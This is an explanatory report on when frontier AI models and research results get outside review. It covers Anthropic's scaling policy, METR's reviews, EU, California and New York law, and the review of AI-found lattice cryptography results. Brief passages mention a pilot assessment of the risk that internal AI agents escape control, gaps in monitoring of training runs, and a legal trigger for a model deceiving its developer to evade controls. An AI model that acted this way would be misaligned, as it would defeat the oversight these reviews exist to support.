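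Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for having the report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious even for someone who cares only about safety, because publishing methods for faster AI research could bring about what the threshold is meant to warn of. A company protecting its commercial lead would also give this reason.

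A compulsory review might not have shown the public much more, because under the policy its reviewers must also protect confidential information, including proprietary details such as a model's design, cost and size. The main gain would have been the reviewers' right to see the whole report and publish whatever wasn't confidential, without the veto Anthropic held in October.

By the October review, Anthropic had announced that it would give independent evaluators more access. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic to have "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, whatever its competitors do.

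### Is a compulsory review now due?

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, it amended its prospectus again to say it had determined "that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

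One day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The difference could, however, determine whether outside review is required. Review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic has announced that the company has crossed it but hasn't named a model that has, so the first condition isn't met and no review is due.

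That reading would make half of the threshold nearly useless as a trigger, because acceleration is a feature of a company's whole research effort and no single model can be shown to double it. Yet the policy describes the threshold, including its acceleration part, as meant to match the definition of highly capable models. It makes more sense to treat the next Risk Report as meeting the first condition if it covers the models driving the acceleration. Anthropic could still use the literal reading, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means.

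The duty also has no fixed date, because it arises when Anthropic publishes a Risk Report. The next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. By early December there was no public sign that a compulsory review had begun. METR's reviews of the August report don't count as compulsory, because Anthropic held at the time that it was not obliged to seek them.

### Letting the company judge its own trigger

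Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, and it has reasons to decide that they haven't. Crossing it can bring a critical reviewer into the company. It can also force a delay, because Anthropic's promises about competitors use the same label, "highly capable". If the company had such a model and clear evidence that no rival was close, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. If every rival with such a model had safer practices, it would have to delay until it caught up with them.

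The evidence for that judgment is also what the company most wants to keep secret. An outsider who suspects that Anthropic has crossed the threshold needs internal figures to show it, but Anthropic can redact them, and nobody outside has a right to see them until the company concludes that it has crossed.

Anthropic's defence is partly practical. It calls outside review an experiment because no organisations or procedures for it are well established yet. Its staff see new models months before anyone else and know which results to distrust. The threshold has also proved hard to define. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR still couldn't rule out a speed-up of either 1.3 times or 3 times, so letting an outsider decide wouldn't have produced a clear answer.

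The policy has some protections against a self-serving decision. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer must receive those reports. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches, or to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns in public. About once a year an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

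The Trust's power to request a review may be the strongest protection, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the August report, reports that the Trust had not used this power. In his analysis of the prospectus, Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he regards as a body more for corporate governance than for AI safety.

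Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. It gave METR the private report and months of access when it could have refused both. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a good deal in its August report that it could have kept quiet, some of it alarming. In November Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, although METR's evidence left room to argue otherwise. It may have done so partly because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. But voluntary review depends on a company's willingness to invite it each time, and a company is least likely to do that when the news is bad.

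A small change would solve much of the problem. The company could still make the decision itself, but send its report to outside reviewers whenever it could not confidently rule out having crossed the threshold. The biology policy's "non-trivial likelihood" test already works roughly like this. Under this rule, Anthropic's private remark in August that a factor above two seemed plausible would have been enough to require a review. Some referrals would be unnecessary, but that seems a modest drawback for a report that comes out two to four times a year.

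### Other companies' policies and the White House Accord

Other developers have made weaker promises. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release called for deeper testing and if such testing was available and feasible. An internal safety group could ask independent experts for an opinion but didn't have to, and the company's leaders made the final decision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 provided for qualified outside experts to take part in evaluations where appropriate. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind promised only to explore how to involve independent third parties. Companies revise these documents often, so the versions now in force may differ.

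In these texts, the company decides whether it needs outside testing and what to do about the findings. Anthropic's rule is stronger because it specifies a situation in which the company can't decline. But Anthropic also decides whether that situation has arisen, so the difference is smaller in practice.

Companies have sometimes gone further than their policies require. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR has also worked with Amazon on a pilot, and has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. At OpenAI it found that some training runs had gone unmonitored, and the company now monitors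 all such runs for its most capable models. That work did not depend on a model crossing a capability threshold.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to use independent evaluators. A public pledge makes it more awkward for a company to use none. But a promise to use evaluators is not a trigger for review, because a trigger must also specify which models they examine, when, and who decides. A company could keep such a promise by inviting a friendly evaluator to test a model it was already sure about.

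### The capsid project under a company policy

Company policies of this kind send models, or reports about models, to outside reviewers, but seldom individual research projects. Suppose Anthropic were the company in the capsid project. A model adapted to design viral shells can't replace a company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress, so it would not count as highly capable under the policy, even if it were good at designing dangerous viruses.

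The biological thresholds would be more relevant. Anthropic would have to consider whether the adapted model could help someone make a weapon and, if so, what protections it needed. Its own staff could do both. A Risk Report would have to cover the model if the company had released it to the public. It would have to cover an internal model only if that model posed much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models, and designing capsids falls into neither category.

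The Trust could ask for an outside review of the report's biology section, and the reviewer might comment on the model. That reviewer would not be approving the laboratory stage or the paper, and would have no reason to look at the individual designs. If the partners wanted an outside reviewer to examine the designs, they would have to arrange it themselves.

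## When the law requires outside evaluation of an AI model

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe company policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only the European rules call for outsiders to test a model before its release, and that duty is in a code that developers can decline to sign. California requires large developers to report how much they involved outside evaluators, but they can report that they involved none. New York's law closely follows California's but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

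### Which models the EU Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Under *Article 51* (European Commission version, updated to July 2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this figure, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the quality of the training data (*Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

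The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just enough for the presumption to apply.

Developers should make this estimate before the main training run starts, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They can use actual or forecast test scores to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but they must supply the evidence, and their duties continue while the Commission considers it. They can't avoid the classification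 by arguing that their safeguards make the model safe.

The definition is relative to competing models, so the level required to be in the class rises over time. A new model could fall outside the class because its competitors are more advanced, even if it could do as much harm as a model that was in the class two years earlier.

### When the Code of Practice calls for outsiders

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. The specific duty to use outside evaluators comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written to help developers comply. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases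 AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance another way.

Under the Code, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The company's own staff must test the model, and so must independent evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. The company must reassess the model if its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident, a near miss or a large change in the model's abilities. An incident can therefore lead to another outside evaluation, although the company needn't repeat work that is still valid.

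Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats twenty business days as suitable for most tests, which is twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. The company still makes its own decision, but it must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted report that explains how the evaluators' findings affected that decision.

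Evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The definition is unclear on whether a fee creates dependence. If a large contract counts as dependence, many firms with the right skills might not qualify.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had a weaker position in October, when Anthropic could veto its review.

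### The two exceptions

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk separately, the developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and that no known change would materially increase the risk.

This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It shouldn't help a company with a new flagship model that scores higher than its predecessor. The weakness is that any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if no outsider has ever tested it, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

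A company could also exempt model B because it resembles model A, complete the rest of B's assessment with its own staff, and then use B as the reference for model C. If each model scored one percentage point higher than the last and the company treated each gain as negligible, the fifth model after A would score five points higher than A without any outside test. The AI Office could object, since it receives the company's reasons, but the text doesn't require the company to compare each new model with the last one that an outsider examined.

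The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it can go ahead without an evaluator but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. The European think tank interface had argued in its *Position Statement* for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The Code is close to this, though it gives the 20 days only as an example.

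Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators. But because evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information, a developer could set conditions that hardly anyone meets. To catch this, the AI Office would have to notice that a company's searches kept failing. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, so the Commission has had little time to test such excuses.

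### California requires disclosure

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a simpler test. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates.

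Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they approach "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model or a substantially modified one, they must summarize their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". These provisions set no minimum for outside involvement, so a company can meet the disclosure requirement on evaluators by reporting that none took part.

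The law can still make a voluntary promise binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promises outside testing of every new model in its framework, it must keep that promise or change the framework. It can make a material change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic covers its statutory duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not be binding in this way.

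According to the California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous. The final law does not require these audits.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports don't automatically lead to an outside evaluation, and most are made after the harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone was hurt as a result.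 They found one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't depend on confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

### New York from January

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition of a covered model. As in California, large developers are those with revenues above $500 million.

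The RAISE Act sets some stricter procedures than SB 53. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, and frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

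The two states' laws differ little on outside evaluation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no mechanism for independent verification in either. New York could add detail later, since its financial regulator has broad power to make rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, and developers will need to check its requirements separately.

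### Proposals in Washington

At the federal level, outside evaluation still depends on pledges such as the White House Accord and on bills that have not become law. One such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), dates from September 2025. Kwon and Casper report that its evaluations would test for scheming and loss of control, and that regulators could request a model's code, training data and weights. The government could then examine far more than the summaries that California receives.

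The White House has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome. New York still amended its law three months later and prepared to enforce it.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough"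 and that the company would rewrite it.

The court standard would matter most to an outside evaluator. Requiring the government to prove its case protects developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons. But evaluators often find that a company hasn't shown its model to be safe, as METR did with Anthropic's evidence on misalignment in October, and such a finding is much weaker than proof that a catastrophe is imminent. Under this bill the company could release the model anyway, whereas a biology laboratory with a borderline proposal has to wait for a recommendation before it gets federal money. Without licensing, new evaluators could start work more easily, but nobody would be responsible for excluding those who are incompetent or too friendly to developers.

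### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Anthropic, for example, had no plans in August to release its "Model 2".

The EU rules are unclear about models that a company uses only internally. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as equivalent to putting a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that handles customers' requests inside the company would probably count. A model that only designs training experiments for its successor might not, and one that also writes the code for a commercial chatbot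 is somewhere in between.

Kwon and Casper think the Act's wording suggests that it covers internal use, because it mentions systems that a company puts into service for its own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and signatories must run lighter tests during development, but the full assessment, with its outside evaluators, is due only before the model goes on the market. A company that kept a model strictly for research could therefore argue that it never had to use outside evaluators.

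California deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using a model internally, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and don't require an outside evaluator. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, though Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". They describe similar duties in New York. Under AIREA, by contrast, the regulator could take enforcement action only over models released outside the company.

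| Law or bill | What triggers its duties | Must outsiders evaluate the model? | Does internal research use count before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; release or a serious incident can require a full assessment | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Unclear, though some duties start during training |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for most duties; release and incidents require reports | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Yes, for large developers |
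| New York RAISE Act, from January | The same compute and revenue tests; release and incidents require reports | No | Yes, for large developers |
| AIREA, a federal bill | Release outside the company | The government would evaluate it | No enforcement |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted a test that developers could apply before a model existed. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the Act's reasoning, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. That is too late to decide whether the model needed checking before release. Developers can estimate compute in advance, which is also one reason the export rule on model weights used it.

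The Commission also points out that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. It calls this number an "imperfect proxy" and may later use benchmarks as well. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether developers can apply them early and easily and whether other people can verify the result.

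This choice means that, as under the export rule, a small but dangerous biological model can fall below every threshold. If it does only one job, it may not even count as a general-purpose model. The California legislature knowingly accepted this risk. It recorded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

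Compute estimates are also imprecise. PPC Land reports that the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so a developer who estimates 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

The revenue test has a different weakness. It spares small firms the cost of writing and updating a framework, but it can also exempt well-funded developers with little revenue. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the world's most capable models. Unless it had an affiliate with high revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer in California and would not have to disclose whether any outsider had tested the model.

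### A rough test or a better one

A rough trigger is easier to enforce because there is less to argue about. An official who suspects that a company has crossed 10²⁶ operations can ask for its computing records. A company also can't avoid the threshold by testing its model badly, since the trigger doesn't depend on test results. Capability is much harder to establish, as METR's wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic shows. If a duty depended on an estimate like that, a company with good lawyers could dispute the estimate until after it had released the model.

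A compute threshold is easy to check but may pick out the wrong models. If better methods let a developer get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵ and would fall outside both American laws without being any safer. Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models but make this problem worse. A capability test would match the rules more closely to the danger, and it would also exempt large but harmless models from unnecessary duties.

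The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a capability test seems to me better than either alone. The threshold brings a developer under the rules early and with little effort, and the developer must then produce evidence to get out. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information. The combination works less well for models below the threshold, because someone outside the company must first suspect that a small model is unusually capable. The developer is supposed to comply if its model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but it has little reason to look for them.

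### The capsid project under these laws

Suppose the company in the capsid project has signed the Code and trained the original model, which has systemic risk under the EU Act. The Commission treats further work by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the adaptation makes the model much better at designing viruses, the company should reassess the biological risk before offering the new version in the EU. This reassessment would normally involve outside evaluators. The company could hardly claim that the new version is no more capable than the old one, because it trained the new version to design viral shells.

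If the university instead adapts another developer's model on its own, the Commission's guidelines say it would normally take on the developer's duties only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵, far more than a project of this size would need.

In California, fine-tuning a large model would not make the university a frontier developer, because the university itself would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations to qualify. The company might already be one, but giving a partner access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deploying it, so work within the partnership would not require a public report. If the company later released the adapted model and was large enough, it would have to disclose to what extent outsiders had evaluated it. None of these laws would require anyone to examine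 the individual capsid designs or the paper describing them.

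## Deciding whether a result needs outside review before publication

Once research is finished, the researchers or their employer usually decide whether outsiders should review the results before publication. In November 2026, Anthropic had to make that decision about mathematical results on encryption.

### Why Anthropic sought outside review

An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had found the results. They concern lattice cryptography, which protects information using math problems that are hard to solve, about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting it because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the encryption now in use. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved two schemes built on lattices with extra algebraic structure: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

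The referral was voluntary. The federal triggers for research on people, dangerous biology or exports did not apply to mathematics meant for open publication, and Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for certain Risk Reports.

Anthropic had done something similar that summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that the company told HAWK's designers in June and agreed the timing of the July announcement with them. The designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the announcement, having already had weeks to check the mathematics. Researchers had been able to look for attacks on HAWK since 2022, and it had survived two rounds of expert review.

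Telling the designers first works when a scheme has a few designers and nobody uses it yet. Because ML-KEM and ML-DSA are official standards, many more people needed a reliable judgment of how serious the result was.

### Who convened the panel

That judgment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It grew out of an effort by Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL in Switzerland to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of remarks by an Ethereum Foundation researcher. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out about 26 results. It is unclear who approached whom.

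CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) records that several members received the results on 16 November. The group published the assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic released its four papers, so the review took two weeks. The review would have been shorter under the original plan. Drake says Anthropic first intended to publish on 25 November, moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving, and then moved it again.

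CIRG lists 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. An Anthropic employee announced the group on social media and then had to explain that it was independent of the company. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website didn't specify how it chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Nothing suggests that CIRG could have stopped Anthropic from publishing.

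The members don't answer to Anthropic, but some have a stake in what the model attacked. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Designers have a reason to play down an attack on their own work, although they are also among the few people who can understand it. In this case Ryan (2026), who is not in the group, also found that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits.

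### What the panel concluded

The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets bigger. That sounds alarming because cryptographers rely on attacks becoming rapidly harder with size.

In simplified form, the algorithm takes about n^(c × log n) steps, where n is the size of each component of the lattice and c depends partly on how many components there are. Both standards use n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the attack would take about 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. If c were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large organisation could run on ordinary computers. If c were 20, it would be 2¹²⁸⁰, which nobody could ever run. The formula alone isn't enough to tell whether the standards are in danger, so somebody has to estimate how much computation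 the attack would actually take.

CIRG did this with help from AI models. It found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks would take much less computation, though they are also far out of reach. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components while n stays at 256, so the slower growth with n doesn't directly affect them. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten real systems. According to Drake, Anthropic's own estimate had dropped from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before publication, which gives some reason for caution.

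Anthropic reported no better attacks using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support, and developing standards based on other kinds of mathematics. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried without success and how much effort they had made, because a failed attack is informative only if others know how much effort went into it.

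On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt the standards faster.

### Rumours, and a finding that stayed secret

News of the review got out, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* attributes the alarm partly to vague posts by employees and to researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. Drake blamed accidental leaks from a review group that was too large and used Slack rather than an encrypted chat service. He still thought the review had done more good than harm.

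Some of the alarm may instead have come from a 2 December announcement by three US security bodies that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the two companies then issued a joint statement with a similar reassurance. The discoveries are separate from the lattice papers and remain unpublished. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that they include a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing and banking apps. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness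 since at least October and OpenAI reproduced it in November.

Commentators disagree about the secrecy. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects that officials won't say which algorithms are affected. He believes the experts who know are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to rely on hints. He fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed and expensive upgrade.

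Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply at different stages. The two-week silence over the lattice papers ended with public proofs and an assessment that named the affected standards. A weakness in systems already in use may justify a much longer silence, since publishing it could help attackers before anyone has switched to a replacement. The longer the silence lasts, though, the more the public needs some outside check on the people keeping the secret. Private disclosure to security agencies is a weak check, because agencies that break codes may want a flaw to stay unfixed.

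### Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

For most AI papers, the only outsiders who look at ethics before formal publication are conference reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers can flag a submission for a separate group of ethics reviewers. Concerns listed on the review form in recent years include discrimination, privacy and security, harmful applications, legal problems such as copyright, and the treatment of human participants. Authors also state on a checklist whether they have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, but answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection.

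The ethics reviewers advise the conference's chairs, who make the decision. Usually the authors have to add an explanation or fix a problem with their data. The chairs can also make acceptance conditional on changes or, rarely, reject a paper on ethical grounds.

At the 2021 meeting, technical reviewers flagged a few hundred of about 9,100 submissions to the main track, roughly 3 per cent. Common problems included using datasets that their creators had withdrawn, missing ethics approval and careless handling of personal information. The conference received over 21,000 submissions in 2025. At the 2021 rate, more than 600 of them would need ethics reviews within a few weeks.

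Few papers may be flagged even if many are risky, because technical reviewers are experts in machine learning and may not recognize a danger in virology or cryptography. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which reads every proposal, often found risks that the applicants had missed. The comparison is loose because that review looks for broader social effects, but its findings suggest that reviewers who see only flagged work will miss many risks.

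NeurIPS also lets authors post their papers online before the conference reviews them. By the time an ethics reviewer objects, the method may have been public for months, and rejection wouldn't remove it. The conference's ethics review is more useful for improving how researchers describe and conduct their work than for containing a dangerous result.

### Publication review inside companies

AI companies review papers before publication too, but most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from a few cases. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether extremists could adapt the model. In August two graduate students published their own replication. OpenAI released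 the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 was sensible, even though critics considered it a publicity stunt and the model looks harmless now. OpenAI published the smallest version first, which gave itself and outsiders time to learn more, but it kept the final decision to itself.

Another problem is that review by people who answer to the company can keep embarrassing findings from the public as easily as dangerous ones. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race. In at least three cases, managers asked authors to avoid presenting Google's technology in a negative light. The same month, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of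 Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she had been fired.

Commercial secrecy has since become a larger part of such reviews. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made its researchers persuade more colleagues before they could publish. When a company delays a paper under such rules, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or its lead over competitors. The company could show them which by recording its reason for each delay and letting an outside reviewer read a sample of the records.

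### Too late, or the first real chance to judge?

One objection to review at this stage is that it comes too late. By then the knowledge exists, colleagues have discussed it, and the researchers want credit for their work. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of two studies of bird flu in ferrets, but one of the researchers had already described the results at a conference in Malta. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared with their methods. The altered viruses already existed, so any risk of a laboratory accident had begun long before anyone reviewed a manuscript.

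Withholding a result may also gain little time. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, a second company reproduced the weakness about a month after the first company was known to have it. Knowing that a result exists can help others find it, because they know where to look.

The opposing argument is that nobody can judge a discovery before someone makes it. If a panel had examined Anthropic's plan to let a model study lattice cryptography, it could not have known that the model would find an attack, that the attack would be impractical, or that three of the four papers would support the security of lattice systems. It might have stopped work that benefited defenders out of caution, or approved the work without learning anything. The panel in November had an actual algorithm and could estimate how much computation it needed.

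Review before publication can still prevent most of the harm if it would come mainly from other people using the information, as in cryptography. But when the work itself is hazardous, as with an enhanced virus, researchers have already taken part of the risk by then, so this review can't replace a check at the planning stage.

Late review also depends on earlier decisions. At the start of a project, a team can decide who will see a worrying result, which outsiders it will call and who can delay publication, without having to predict the result. If it doesn't, it has to find reviewers and agree terms while rumours spread and a publication date approaches.

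### Questions to ask before release

A manager with a finished result could use these questions to decide whether to send it out for review.

1. What could a reader do with this that they can't do now, and at what cost? If nobody on the team can estimate the cost, as few people could for the lattice attack, that is enough reason to consult an outsider.
2. Who would be harmed, and could they protect themselves if they heard first? HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme, but people with a new vulnerability to a virus may have no such option.
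3. Which part is dangerous? A team may be able to publish a finding while holding back code, model weights or a few designs.
4. How long would a delay help? A month is valuable if defenders can use it, and worth little if they can't.
5. Are the reviewers independent of both the organisation and whatever the result threatens? If everyone qualified has a stake, the panel should include people with opposing ones.
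6. Who already knows, and how are they communicating? A larger panel has more expertise and more ways to leak.
7. Who decides if the reviewers object, and when will the public learn that a review took place? The manager should settle both before sending anything. Agreeing to restrict publication can also bring the material under export controls.

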